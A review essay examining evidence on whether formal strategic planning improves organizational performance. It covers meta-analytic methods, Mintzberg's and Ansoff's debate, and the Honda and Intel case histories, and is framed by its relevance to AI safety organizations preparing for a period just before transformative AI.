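# Does formal strategic planning improve organizational performance? The evidence and its bearing on AI safety organizations and labs

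## What strategic planning is and how its effect is measured

Formal strategic planning is a scheduled, systematic process in which an organization analyses itself and its surroundings, sets goals and writes down how it will reach them. Companies, government agencies and charities all do it. Since about 1970, management researchers have studied whether organizations that plan this way perform better than those that do not. They measure performance by profit, growth, survival, efficiency or achievement of the organization's own goals.

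Strategic planning is popular, but opinion about its worth is divided. It ranked first among 25 management tools in Bain's *Management Tools & Trends* survey of 1,268 managers in the autumn of 2017. Wolf and Floyd (2013), in *Strategic Planning Research*, cite a large survey from 2006 in which only 11% of managers were satisfied with the results of their planning, while Amoo, Lodorfos and Mahtab (2022), in *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research*, interpret Bain's surveys as evidence of high satisfaction. George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, summarize the arguments of two of the best-known critics. Henry Mintzberg argued in 1994 that planning differs from strategic thinking and need not contribute to it. Roger Martin argued twenty years later that plans lull managers into believing they can control strategy.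 If either is right, planning could waste an organization's time or even harm it.

Whether planning works matters to people who work on AI safety because some of them are being urged to plan for a crunch period. This is the time just before transformative AI (AI that would change the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did), when decisions about AI safety would be most urgent and time shortest. Eli Tyre (2021), in *How do we prepare for final crunch time?*, put its length at a few months to a few years. In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grantmaker, tied it to the point at which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. On the AI Futures blog in 2025, a group of forecasters urged AI companies to plan beforehand, since a leading company might then have only weeks to decide whether to trust a powerful system it did not understand.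 A 2026 memo to policy groups, *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, gives similar advice, on the ground that a crisis leaves no time to think. All this advice assumes that planning ahead helps. If it doesn't, a small organization loses research time, because its researchers would have to write the plan.

### The steps of a strategic plan

Most definitions describe strategic planning as a sequence in which an organization states its mandate and mission, analyses its own strengths and weaknesses and its surroundings, picks out the few issues that matter most, and sets goals and strategies to deal with them. A hospital might record that it has good surgeons but old buildings, note that the local population is ageing, single out the shortage of beds for elderly patients, and set a goal of opening a new ward within three years, with a named manager and a yearly review.

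Strategic planning is easy to confuse with budgeting, forecasting and project planning. The hospital's budget divides next year's money among departments, its forecast estimates how many elderly patients will arrive, and its project plan schedules the building of the ward. Each can contribute to a strategic plan or follow from one, but none of them involves choosing what the hospital should be trying to do. However, some of the definitions that Wolf and Floyd collected count budgeting as part of strategic planning.

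Researchers also disagree about where strategic planning ends. In the review by George and colleagues, one definition from 1979 runs from the mission statement through implementation and control, and another from 1982 requires a system for monitoring results. The review notes that most studies treat planning only as a way of formulating strategy. Under that narrower definition, an organization that writes a careful plan and never uses it still counts as a planner, though it might not under the broader ones.

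### From corporate departments to government

Formal planning of this kind was rare in the early 1950s. A 1963 *BusinessWeek* article, quoted in *From SOFT approach to SWOT analysis, a historical reconstruction* (Puyt, Lie and Madsen, 2024), called it "an emerging art" that only a handful of the largest corporations had practised ten years before. The article was partly publicity for the Stanford Research Institute, which sold large companies a subscription to its reports on long-range planning. In 1965 the institute's planning group devised a way to sort managers' judgements into what was satisfactory now, future opportunities, present faults and future threats. Puyt and colleagues trace SWOT analysis (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats) to this method, though several earlier reviews credit Harvard Business School.

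Corporations hired specialists to run the planning process. Whittington, Yakis-Douglas and colleagues (2017) compared job advertisements for strategic planners from 1960 to 2003 and found that employers asked for less forecasting and economic analysis as business conditions grew more turbulent.

Governments began adopting strategic planning in the 1980s, during reforms that brought private-sector management into public bodies. According to George and colleagues, the reasoning was that a method that helped firms should help agencies too. Best Value in England and Wales and the GPRA Modernization Act in the United States both drew on strategic planning, mostly by requiring public bodies to set goals and report on them. Because agencies under these mandates did not choose to plan, comparing them with others avoids one source of error, but they may plan only for show.

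In Bain's surveys, the share of company managers who reported using strategic planning fell from 88% in 2006 to 48% in 2017, a period in which they cut back on management tools of every kind. Bain's *Management Tools & Trends 2023* (2023) reports 27% usage for the nearest item, "Dynamic Strategic Planning and Budgeting", but the change of name makes this figure hard to compare with the earlier ones.

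Academic interest in planning dropped sooner and further. Wolf and Floyd counted 32 articles on planning in the *Strategic Management Journal* from 1980 to 1989 and only nine from 1990 onwards. They date the turn to 1994, when a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) seemed to settle whether planning improves performance, and Mintzberg published a book attacking the practice. Much of the evidence therefore describes companies of the 1970s and 1980s.

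### Measuring planning and performance

The simplest studies sorted firms into planners and non-planners, sometimes with a middle group, based on whether they had a written long-range plan. A family business with a two-page mission statement and a corporation with a planning department can both count as planners under this method. Amoo and colleagues blame these crude categories for part of the inconsistency in the results.

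Later researchers mostly used formality scales. A manager fills in a questionnaire, which is scored, about whether the firm has a mission statement, how it analyses its environment, how far written goals and action plans govern behaviour, and whether planning follows a schedule. Some scales also cover comprehensiveness (how many alternatives the organization weighs before choosing) or participation (how many people beyond the top managers take part). Of the 31 studies that George and colleagues pooled, 27 measured formality, seven participation and six comprehensiveness. Other researchers interview managers and read the planning documents, which shows more accurately what the organization does but takes so long that samples stay small.

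Fifteen of those 31 studies measured performance financially, using measures such as profit or sales growth, and ten measured effectiveness, meaning whether the organization achieved its goals. The data may come from published accounts or from managers, who rate their own firm, often against its competitors. For private firms and non-profits, managers' ratings are frequently the only data available.

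Each measure has a weakness. Profit is a poor measure of a public agency or a charity. Survival is easy to record, but a survey of existing firms misses those that planned and then failed. Goal achievement suits every kind of organization, but it favours planners somewhat circularly, because an organization with written goals can point to the ones it met and can also write goals that are easy to meet. Amoo and colleagues add that most studies connect the plan directly to performance without checking whether anyone carried it out.

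### What a correlation means

Most of these studies report their result as a correlation (*r*), a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two variables move together. If *r* is 0, knowing how much a firm plans doesn't help predict how well it performs, at least with a straight line. If *r* is 1, the amount of planning predicts performance exactly. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's usual benchmarks, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is moderate.

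Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with planning. These shares look tiny, and a second conversion is often easier to grasp. If half of the organizations plan, and the better-performing half of all the organizations count as successes, the success rate is 0.5 + *r*/2 among planners and 0.5 - *r*/2 among non-planners. An *r* of 0.12 therefore means that 56 of every 100 planners succeed, against 44 of every 100 non-planners.

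| Correlation (*r*) | Share of variation (*r*²) | Success rate, planners | Success rate, non-planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 55% | 45% |
| 0.12 | 1.4% | 56% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 70% | 30% |

A correlation of 0.12 is a weak predictor of any single firm's performance, but a gap of twelve points would interest most managers if planning caused it. Converting the correlation into a gap does not establish whether planning is the cause.

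Chance also affects the measured correlation, especially in small samples. The studies that George and colleagues pooled covered 278 organizations on average, but the smallest had 14. If the true correlation were 0.25, the correlation measured in a study of 278 organizations would usually fall between 0.14 and 0.36. In a study of 14, it could easily fall anywhere from -0.32 to 0.69, so two small studies can have opposite results by chance alone.

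### Pooling many studies

A meta-analysis averages the correlations from many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The results must first be on the same scale, so where a study reports only a regression, George and colleagues recover the correlation from the *t*-statistic (the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom (df, roughly the sample size): *r* = √(*t*²/(*t*² + df)). They then apply Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 - *r*)), which makes the sampling error depend almost entirely on sample size, with a variance of about 1/(*n* - 3) for a study of *n* organizations.

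A fixed-effect model assumes that the true correlation is the same everywhere, for Norwegian municipalities as for American banks, and that study results differ only by chance. A random-effects model allows each study its own true correlation and estimates the average of them. It adds the variance between true correlations, written τ² (tau squared), to each study's sampling variance, and weights the study by the inverse of the sum, 1/(1/(*n* - 3) + τ²). Under a fixed-effect model, a study of 1,815 organizations would count more than six times as much as one of 278. With the τ² of 0.032 that George and colleagues estimated, it counts only about 9% more, because a larger sample reduces a study's sampling variance but not the variance between true correlations.

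Analysts call these real differences between studies heterogeneity, and usually measure it with I-squared (I²), the percentage of the observed variation in results that chance alone would not produce. They first calculate Q, the weighted sum of the squared distances between each result and the average. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would be close to the number of results minus one. The 2019 analysis had 87 correlations and a Q of 1,020.6, so I² = (1,020.6 - 86)/1,020.6, or 91.6%.

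An I² that high means the average doesn't describe any particular setting very well. τ measures how far apart the settings are, which I², as a percentage, does not. Here τ is about 0.18, so roughly a third of true correlations would lie more than 0.18 above or below the average on Fisher's scale. Analysts then look for moderators, which are conditions, such as firm size, under which the relationship is stronger or weaker.

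### Correlations that planning did not cause

Poor measurement usually makes a correlation look smaller than it is. If only 70% of the variation in planning scores and 70% of the variation in performance scores reflect real differences, a true correlation of 0.30 will show up as 0.21. Four other problems can produce a positive correlation even where planning has no effect, and pooling more studies that share one of these problems does not remove the resulting bias.

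Common-source bias arises when the same person reports both the planning and the performance. A manager who is proud of the company will tend to rate it highly on both. Of the 31 studies in the 2019 analysis, 24 used data from a single source. Researchers can avoid this bias by taking performance data from a separate source, such as audited accounts or an inspectorate.

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. George and colleagues searched only journals in one academic index, which excluded unpublished work. Analysts check for this bias with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a shortage of small studies with disappointing results is a warning sign. Two common statistical tests for this asymmetry, Begg's and Egger's, disagreed in this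 case.

Selection effects arise when firms that choose to plan differ from those that don't in ways that affect performance. Suppose that planning has no effect and that, because of their size, 60 of 100 large firms succeed but only 40 of 100 small ones. Suppose also that 80 of the large firms plan but only 20 of the small ones, since large firms have staff to spare for it. The 100 planners then include 48 successful large firms and 8 successful small ones, or 56 in all. The 100 non-planners include 12 and 32, or 44 in all. This is the same pattern as *r* = 0.12 in the table above, even though planning had no effect on success.

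Researchers can correct for firm size if they have recorded it. One method is propensity score matching, which pairs firms that plan with firms that don't but were about equally likely to, based on their recorded characteristics. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded characteristics, and the data seldom include a chief executive's talent.

Reverse causation means that performance affects planning. It can raise the correlation between the two, because a profitable firm can afford a planning department and away-days for its managers, while a struggling firm may cut both. It can also lower the correlation, when firms start to plan because they are in trouble. Measuring planning first and performance some years later only partly solves this, since firms that were profitable before they began to plan will often stay profitable for reasons that predate the planning.

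## The arguments for formal planning and the case for emergent strategy

A correlation between planning and performance is easier to interpret if there is a reason to expect one. Supporters expect planning to improve performance because it should fit the organization to its surroundings, help managers compare options, direct effort towards goals and coordinate departments. Critics answer that good strategies usually arise outside formal plans, and that formal planning can stop managers from noticing them.

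### How planning should help

In the Harvard policy model, which George and colleagues associate with Kenneth Andrews, an organization does well when its strategy fits its environment. The new ward for elderly patients in the earlier hospital example would use one of the hospital's strengths, its surgeons' skill, to meet a growing need. A SWOT analysis helps managers spot such matches because it makes them look at the organization and its environment together. But it works only if they judge the organization's strengths correctly, and the hospital's managers may not know how well it treats elderly patients until it has treated more of them.

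Synoptic planning theory holds that systematic analysis leads to better decisions than intuition. Igor Ansoff, whose influential book *Corporate Strategy* (1965) drew on his experience at the aircraft maker Lockheed, described a procedure for such analysis in 1964. Mintzberg quotes the description in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part I* (1994). The firm sets objectives, measures the gap between them and its current position, and searches for a strategy to close it. If a strategy closes only part of the gap, the firm accepts it provisionally and looks for another to add. If it does little or makes things worse, the firm rejects it. A hospital that is 40 beds short might provisionally accept a ward with 30 beds, then consider home care as a way to free the other ten. The procedure should turn up options that a hurried manager would overlook and eliminate poor ones before anyone spends money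 on them. It is harder to follow when the options differ in ways that nobody can measure on a single scale.

Applied to organizations, the goal-setting theory of psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham predicts that concrete goals will improve performance because employees will know what matters most and managers will spend money and time on it. Much of the original evidence concerns individuals working on defined tasks, so applying the theory to a whole organization, whose departments may have conflicting goals, is an extrapolation.

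Wolf and Floyd add that planning helps departments coordinate. A hospital opening a new ward needs a building, nurses and operating theatre time in the same month, and a written plan lets each department see what the others will do. Planning may also reduce managers' position bias, the tendency to see the organization's problems from the standpoint of their own department. Wolf and Floyd call these effects proximate outcomes, as distinct from distal outcomes such as profit. A plan can improve coordination without improving distal outcomes if the idea behind it is bad.

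An organization can also get some of these benefits separately. It can set goals without analysing its environment, or coordinate its departments with a shared calendar. A study that finds planners do better therefore doesn't show which part of planning helped them.

### Logical incrementalism

James Brian Quinn interviewed executives at large companies in the 1970s and concluded that their most important strategies seldom came out of formal planning. The executives had a general direction in mind but committed themselves in stages. Decisions about acquisitions, reorganization and government relations moved at different speeds because the information and support each needed arrived at different times. An executive might commission a study, let a small project go ahead, win over colleagues who would have opposed a full proposal, and announce a strategy only when much of it was under way. Quinn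 called this logical incrementalism because the executives chose to proceed in steps and tried to keep the steps consistent with one another.

The main argument for working this way is that waiting gives managers more information. If the hospital doesn't know whether demand from elderly patients will last, it can convert six beds and watch how quickly they fill before building a ward. Gradual commitment also has a political use. Mintzberg (1994), in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II*, draws on Quinn to describe how planners can make managers aware of new options and broaden support for action until a consensus forms.

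Some decisions, however, can't be made in steps. A hospital can't build part of an operating theatre as a trial, and a rival may take the best site while the hospital experiments. Quinn's account also only partly supports the idea that strategies form without anyone intending them. George and colleagues group it with Mintzberg's work on emergent strategy, but Quinn's executives knew roughly where they wanted to go.

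### Deliberate and emergent strategy

Mintzberg defined strategy as a pattern in what an organization does, whether or not anyone planned it. This lets researchers compare the strategy that leaders intended with the one the organization realized. Suppose the hospital planned both the ward for elderly patients and a new maternity unit. It opened the ward, which was a deliberate strategy, meaning one that leaders intended and then carried out. It dropped the maternity unit when the money ran out, making it an unrealized strategy. Meanwhile its orthopaedic surgeons began to send patients home on the day of their operations, other departments copied them, and three years later day surgery was a large part of the hospital's work. Day surgery was an emergent strategy, a consistent pattern that nobody had intended beforehand. The realized strategy consisted of the ward and day surgery.

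Mintzberg and Waters (1985) treated deliberate and emergent strategy as the ends of a continuum. A perfectly deliberate strategy would require precise intentions, shared by almost everyone in the organization and carried out without outside interference. A perfectly emergent strategy would require consistent behaviour with no intention behind it. Both are rare, and they placed eight types of strategy along the continuum.

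| Type | Where the strategy comes from |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders write down precise intentions and use budgets and controls to carry them out |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader has a personal vision and can change it at any time |
| Ideological | Members share a set of beliefs and hold to it firmly |
| Umbrella | Leaders set broad limits, and other people choose what to do within them |
| Process | Leaders control hiring, structure and procedures, and leave the content to others |
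| Unconnected | A fairly independent unit follows a pattern of its own |
| Consensus | Members adjust to one another until their actions converge |
| Imposed | An outside force, such as a regulator or parent company, dictates or limits what the organization does |

Only the planned type closely matches formal strategic planning. An entrepreneur with a clear vision but no written plan also acts deliberately. A survey that classifies firms by whether they have such plans would still count the entrepreneur's company as a non-planner, along with firms that have no strategy. Comparing planners with non-planners is therefore different from comparing firms with and without strategies.

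In *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*, a blog post that discusses the Harvard strategist Michael Porter, Mintzberg repeated his view from 1987 that all strategy-making "walks on two feet, one deliberate, the other emergent". An organization needs some deliberate strategy to keep control and some emergent strategy to learn. Mintzberg objected to the formal procedures that planners recommended for the deliberate part, but he did not argue that emergent strategies are better.

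### Mintzberg's three fallacies

Planners had usually blamed managers when planning failed. George Steiner's survey of several hundred mostly large companies identified a lack of support from top management and an unwelcoming climate as common obstacles. Mintzberg argued that planning itself weakens managers' commitment by taking strategy away from them, and that planners then blame them for lacking it. General Electric had the best-known planning system in America and, in Mintzberg's view, perhaps too much support for it at the top, yet Jack Welch scrapped the system in the early 1980s after becoming chief executive. Mintzberg traced such problems to three mistaken assumptions, which he called fallacies.

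The fallacy of predetermination is the belief that an organization can know its future well enough to fix a course in advance. Mintzberg argues that a plan makes sense only if the organization can control its environment, predict it or count on it to stay the same. Ansoff's book defined a firm's planning horizon as the period over which it could forecast to within about 20%, and Mintzberg asks how a firm could possibly know how long that period is. He cites the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, who considered it "practically impossible" to forecast discontinuities such as new technologies or price increases. Makridakis and Robin Hogarth concluded in 1981 that forecasts two or more years ahead were notoriously inaccurate. Mintzberg infers that planning fails when conditions change sharply, which is when an organization most needs a new strategy.

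This inference depends on plans being rigid as well as forecasts being poor. Mintzberg calls a flexible plan an oxymoron, because changing one part of an integrated plan means changing the rest. He cites a passage from W. A. Lewis's book on economic planning about planners who have made thousands of calculations to fit a plan together. A company's plan can be much looser. It might describe three possible futures and what the company would do in each. Accurate forecasts of discontinuities several years ahead would count against Mintzberg's argument. So would a finding that planners in unpredictable industries change course as quickly as non-planners and perform at least as well.

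The fallacy of detachment is the belief that people can make good strategy at a distance from the work. Planning systems give senior managers figures and summaries on the assumption that these contain everything important. Mintzberg argues that such data arrive late, omit what nobody can count and average away the details that would explain a problem. He cites studies in which effective managers rely heavily on gossip and hearsay, and infers that executives who depend on reports mostly fail to make strategies at all. His most vivid example is the Battle of Passchendaele in the First World War. The British plan made no allowance for the rain, and the army's chief of staff reportedly learned only afterwards that he had been sending men through deep mud. The battle is an extreme case of the harm detachment can do, and isn't evidence of how often such harm occurs.

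In *When Henry Met Fritz*, Foss, McCaffrey and Dorobat (2021) argue that Mintzberg never gave his critique a full theoretical basis, and they find one in the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. Hayek held that useful knowledge is scattered among many people. Some of it is also tacit, meaning the people who have it cannot fully put it into words. An experienced nurse may sense which patients will cope at home without being able to write a rule for it, so even an excellent reporting system would not pass that knowledge to head office.

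The detachment argument is strong against leaving strategy to a planning department but weaker against planning itself. If nurses, surgeons and ward managers wrote a hospital's plan, much of their knowledge would affect it even if they couldn't write all of it down. The argument would fail if, in otherwise similar organizations, strategies written by head offices or specialist planners did as well as those written by people close to operations.

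The fallacy of formalization is the belief that a procedure can create a strategy. Planning relies on analysis, which breaks a problem into parts, whereas a new strategy requires synthesis, which combines things in a new way. Mintzberg says he has never seen a planning diagram with a box that explains how to do this. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who standardized factory work, insisted on understanding a job fully before writing a procedure for it, but Mintzberg finds no sign that the planning writers studied how managers make strategy. In an interview published by Puyt and Antoniou (2026) in *Perspectives in Strategy*, he illustrated synthesis with IKEA. A worker took the legs off a table to fit it into his car, and somebody realized that customers would have to do the same, which led the company to flat-pack furniture. Mintzberg concludes that formal planning can only work out the details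 of a strategy that somebody already has, extrapolate an old one or copy another organization's.

Analysis is different from synthesis, but a procedure might still make synthesis more likely. For example, requiring everyone at a meeting to propose three alternatives may produce more ideas, even though it doesn't explain where ideas come from. Mintzberg accepts that fixing the time and participants of a strategy retreat can help, but he objects to an agenda that assigns goals to the morning and strengths and weaknesses to the afternoon. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much structure a group can have before the structure stops it from thinking.

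The formalization argument is also hard to refute as Mintzberg states it, because when a planner has a creative idea, he credits the person and not the planning. A fairer test would assign some groups to follow a planning procedure and let similar groups work as they liked, then have judges rate the strategies without knowing which groups had followed the procedure. If the planning groups' strategies were at least as original and as likely to work, that would be evidence against the argument.

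### What Mintzberg did not reject

Mintzberg wanted organizations to keep writing plans, but to use them to work out the consequences of strategies they already had. He therefore proposed renaming strategic planning "strategic programming". He had studied a supermarket chain whose founder decided to expand into shopping centres based on a personal vision of the company. The company then used planning to decide how many stores to open and when.

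Programming has three steps. Planners first codify the strategy, stating it clearly enough for other people to act on and removing inconsistencies. They then elaborate it into smaller strategies, programmes and action plans. Finally, they convert these into changes in budgets, objectives and routine procedures. Mintzberg warns that codifying a strategy loses some of its nuance, and admits that how organizations convert plans into budgets "remains a mystery".

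Managers can use the resulting plans for communication and control. The plans set out what each department must do, and they can help win support from outsiders, such as lenders and suppliers, who need to know what the organization intends. Managers can also compare results with the plan and use the differences when they reconsider strategy. These functions overlap a good deal with the coordination and goal-setting benefits that supporters of planning expect. Mintzberg disagrees with those supporters mainly about whether managers can also discover a strategy through planning.

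Mintzberg also thinks that programming best suits large organizations in stable conditions, particularly those with expensive equipment and simple, closely linked operations, such as airlines, retail banks and post offices. It can harm organizations that need to learn as they go. He thinks that hospitals and universities have wasted a great deal of time on ill-conceived strategic planning, and that small entrepreneurial firms may be happy to do without planners. He would therefore approve of a schedule for building the hospital's new ward, but would doubt that the planning process was a good way to decide whether the hospital needed one.

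Planners have other work in his scheme. They can look for emergent strategies in obscure parts of the organization, for example by noticing a new type of customer in the sales figures, and judge whether to spread them. They can also study specific questions for managers who don't have time to read the data, and provoke managers into questioning their assumptions. He doesn't count any of this as planning, although many planning departments probably would.

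### The exchange between Ansoff and Mintzberg

Mintzberg (1990), in *The design school*, attacked the assumptions behind the Harvard policy model. In that model, the chief executive consciously designs a strategy to fit the organization's abilities to its environment, and states it explicitly before anyone carries it out. Mintzberg objected that an organization often cannot learn its strengths and weaknesses by thinking about them. A company that enters a new business, for example, finds out whether it is good at it by trying. He added that explicit strategies are hard to change, and that separating thinkers from doers prevents the thinkers from learning.

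Ansoff, a self-described "40-year card carrying member" of one of the schools Mintzberg had dismissed, replied in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1991. He objected that Mintzberg gave too little evidence and turned a description of how some organizations behave into advice for all of them. He accepted that trial and error could work where change is slow and gradual, but argued that in a turbulent environment conditions change before a firm can learn from its own experiments. In his view, analysis lets the firm start responding earlier and avoid trying options that are unlikely to work.

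Ansoff also thought that Mintzberg had misdescribed him. He said he belonged to a "holistic school", which dealt with the abilities and processes an organization needs to carry out a strategy as well as with planning. Moussetis (2011), in *Ansoff revisited*, likewise finds Ansoff's work much more comprehensive than the literature suggests. Ansoff had himself recognized one of planning's main failures, writing that a substantial majority of firms had suffered "paralysis by analysis", in which they made strategic plans and never implemented them (reproduced in Thinkers50's *Strategy, Seriously*). He took this as a reason to build a broader system around planning, whereas Mintzberg took similar failures as a reason to expect less of it.

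Mintzberg's 1991 reply, "Learning 1, Planning 0", relied on Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market. By the managers' own account, the company succeeded there with a product they had not expected to sell best. The example shows that a strategy can emerge and succeed, but one case is not enough to tell how often this happens or whether better planning would have worked too. Strategy writers have used Honda to support opposing theories (Mair 1999, *Learning from Japan*).

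Mintzberg did not refute several of Ansoff's points in their exchange. According to Puyt and Antoniou, he never engaged with the holistic school. When they interviewed him in 2025, he didn't remember it, and he objected to calling an analytical technique holistic, since holism requires synthesis as well as analysis. The objection to the name is fair, but it doesn't answer Ansoff's claim about speed. That claim has a weakness too, because analysis gives a firm a head start only if someone can see the change coming.

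### Planning as false comfort

In a 2014 *Harvard Business Review* article, Roger Martin called strategic planning a "big lie", though his objection differed from Mintzberg's. In Martin's view, a strategy is a bet on what customers and competitors will do. Managers find making that bet uncomfortable, and planning lets them replace it with a list of projects and a budget. They can set spending but not revenue, which depends on customers, so a detailed plan makes them feel in control of the part of the future they control least.

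Martin wanted leaders to choose deliberately which customers to serve and how to win them, which puts him closer to the Harvard policy model than to emergent strategy. If his argument is right, planning will raise managers' confidence more than it improves results, and so could inflate their ratings of their own firms.

### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the dispute is over what "planning" means. Mintzberg reserves the word for a formal procedure that breaks strategy-making into explicit steps and produces an integrated set of decisions. Without this restriction, he argues, the word covers everything managers do and is unnecessary. Wolf and Floyd define strategic planning more loosely, as a "more or less formalized" periodic process, and say that one of its purposes is to coordinate emerging decisions.

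Many companies meet the looser definition in a way Mintzberg would not object to. Oregon State University's *Intended and Realized Strategies*, a textbook chapter, describes a common arrangement in which headquarters sets a mission, performance targets and spending budgets, and divisional managers have considerable freedom to adapt and experiment. Wolf and Floyd would call this strategic planning, while Mintzberg and Waters would probably call much of it an umbrella strategy, even if they all agreed on every fact about the company, including whether the arrangement worked.

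Ansoff and Mintzberg also disagree about facts, most clearly about unstable environments. Ansoff expects analysis to be most valuable when change is fast and discontinuous, while Mintzberg expects formal planning to do the most harm in those conditions. They also disagree about where strategies begin. If strategies come from planning, researchers who trace successful ones back to their origins should often find that they first appeared in a planning document. If Mintzberg is right, researchers should find that the strategies began as a leader's idea or an unplanned experiment, and that the plan came later.

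Managers who meet to think about strategy may do better than managers who never do, but that would be consistent with Mintzberg's view, since he favours strategic thinking. Testing the value of formality requires comparing organizations that give strategy similar attention but differ in how far they follow a schedule and write things down. Supporters of formal planning expect the more formal organizations to do better, whereas Mintzberg expects them to do worse in hospitals, universities and firms that depend on new ideas. If the more formal organizations did better there too, his account would need serious revision.

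The average correlation between planning and performance is a poor test of these arguments. George and colleagues reason that if the critics are right, planning should have no effect or a negative one "across the board". Mintzberg's position doesn't imply that, because he expects programming to help large organizations in stable conditions. The complexity theory that George and colleagues cite doesn't imply it either, because it holds that planning may suit routine organizations and fail in complex ones. If planning helped banks and post offices and harmed research laboratories, a sample with enough banks and post offices would still produce a positive average.

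## Case histories of how strategies formed

Unlike an average correlation, a case history can trace a single strategy to its origin. It can therefore test the two sides' rival predictions about whether strategies start in plans or enter them later. Much of the argument has centred on Honda and Intel. Robert Grant's study of large oil companies adds firms that kept planning after their markets became hard to predict.

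### Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market

In 1975 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) advised the British government on the country's failing motorcycle industry. British makers' share of the American market for medium and large motorcycles had fallen from 11% to 1% in six years, while Honda's had reached 43%. BCG attributed the Japanese lead to the experience curve, the tendency of a product's unit cost to fall as a company's total output grows. Honda had made huge numbers of small motorcycles in Japan, which lowered its costs. It could then charge less abroad and sell more, which lowered its costs again. Honda repeated the process with larger motorcycles, and the British gave up each class as it became unprofitable.

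BCG had no figures for Honda's costs and used falling prices as a guide to them. Mair also points out that the 120-page report has only two short passages on how Honda entered the American market. A Harvard teaching case based on the report added detail and made the entry look like the result of a clear plan.

The management scholar Richard Pascale doubted this account and interviewed the executives who had set up Honda's American business. He published their very different story in 1984. *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda* (Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron, 2016) has since filled in the sequence of events with company interviews and other records.

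Takeo Fujisawa, who ran the commercial side of Honda, sent Kihachiro Kawashima to Los Angeles in 1959 with two assistants. Kawashima recalled having "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". He had proposed a target of 10% of American motorcycle imports. Fujisawa authorized $1 million without questioning the figure or asking when the business would break even. The first stock was 300 motorcycles. A quarter were the 50cc Super Cub, and the rest were larger models, which the team expected to sell best. By the spring of 1960, some 40 dealers were selling about 100 motorcycles a month, mostly the larger ones. Then clutches began to fail and engines began to leak oil, because American customers rode the motorcycles harder than Honda's engineers had allowed for.

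Kawashima recalled the faulty models, which left him with the Super Cub. Motorcycle dealers had shown little interest in it, so his team took it to sporting-goods shops, hardware stores and lawn-mower repairers. Honda sold 1,315 motorcycles in America in 1960 and 227,600 in 1965. The advertising slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" appeared only in 1963, when sales were already rising. Kawashima had preferred another agency's proposal until his head of sales persuaded him to change his mind.

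Mintzberg took this as a near-perfect example of emergent strategy. He argued that a proper planning process would have eliminated the Super Cub at the start, since the managers thought it unlikely to sell. He was guessing what planners would have done, and they might also have tested the larger motorcycles on American roads before shipping them and avoided the recall.

Michael Goold, who co-wrote the BCG report, replied that he and his colleagues had been looking for a strategy for the British firms, not trying to find out how Honda formed its own. He thought BCG's kind of analysis could test strategies but not generate them. He understood Mintzberg's alternative as trying new models and building on whatever sold, which he thought was no use to an industry close to bankruptcy. Mintzberg denied that he was recommending random experiments and said he wanted managers to put themselves where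 the market could surprise them. He also counted the British industry's further decline after 1975 against BCG, but the industry was already collapsing before the consultants arrived, and Mair objects that the sequence of events doesn't show that BCG caused the decline.

The executives' story leaves out much of what Honda had done in Japan. In 1952 Fujisawa had bypassed the motorcycle dealers there and sold the Cub, a small engine that clipped on to a bicycle, through bicycle shops. In 1956 he asked the company's founder, Soichiro Honda, for a small motorcycle with mass appeal, which became the Super Cub. Fujisawa chose the United States himself, overruling managers who wanted to concentrate on Europe and Asia. He also built a factory to mass-produce the Super Cub at low cost, and spoke of it as a step towards an international Honda. The low costs that BCG emphasized therefore came from a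 deliberate investment, even if the team in Los Angeles discovered by accident which model would sell there.

It is uncertain how much of this was an accident. Kawashima remembered that head office expected the larger machines to do well, but according to a company history that Mair cites, Fujisawa intended the Super Cub as a weapon in the American market from the start. The conclusion also depends on which years the account covers. In 1966 the boom ended, and Honda's monthly American sales fell from about 20,000 to 8,000 and at worst to 2,000. Fujisawa blamed complacency over an ageing design. The recovery in the late 1960s came from larger motorcycles, the kind the team had expected to sell in 1959.

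Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron propose that Kawashima may have been asking himself what his old boss, Fujisawa, would do, rather than following orders or simply seizing opportunities. He had worked under Fujisawa since 1951. Around the time of the recall, the retailer Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, and Kawashima refused without consulting Fujisawa. He later angered some dealers by demanding payment before delivery. Both decisions put sales at risk, but they resembled things Fujisawa had done in Japan, where he had dropped a large customer to avoid depending on it and had repeatedly demanded payment in advance.

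The resemblance doesn't prove that Kawashima reasoned this way, but Takayuki Kobayashi, the last survivor of the original team, gave the idea some support. He said the team didn't need to consult Fujisawa on daily decisions because they had learned Honda's philosophy. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron conclude that such a strategy is neither deliberate nor emergent. It is fairly close to the ideological type that Mintzberg and Waters described, in which shared beliefs guide people without detailed instructions.

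Richard Rumelt, a strategy professor who had written a teaching case based on the BCG report, reviewed the dispute in 1996. He concluded that BCG's data could not prove that Honda had intended its expansion, and that Pascale's could not rule out a coherent logic behind it. Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, thought there was no true story to argue about. He drew the lesson that a business with a distinctive ability, innovative products and the right sales channels can succeed whether it got there by planning or luck. Managers can use that lesson, but it concerns what Honda was good at and doesn't show whether planning would have made such a success more likely.

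### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel created the market for dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. It also made microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, but for years it regarded them as the lesser business. Andrew Grove, one of Intel's leaders, wrote in a passage reproduced on the business website Commoncog that ten years after the company entered the memory market, "Intel still stood for memories".

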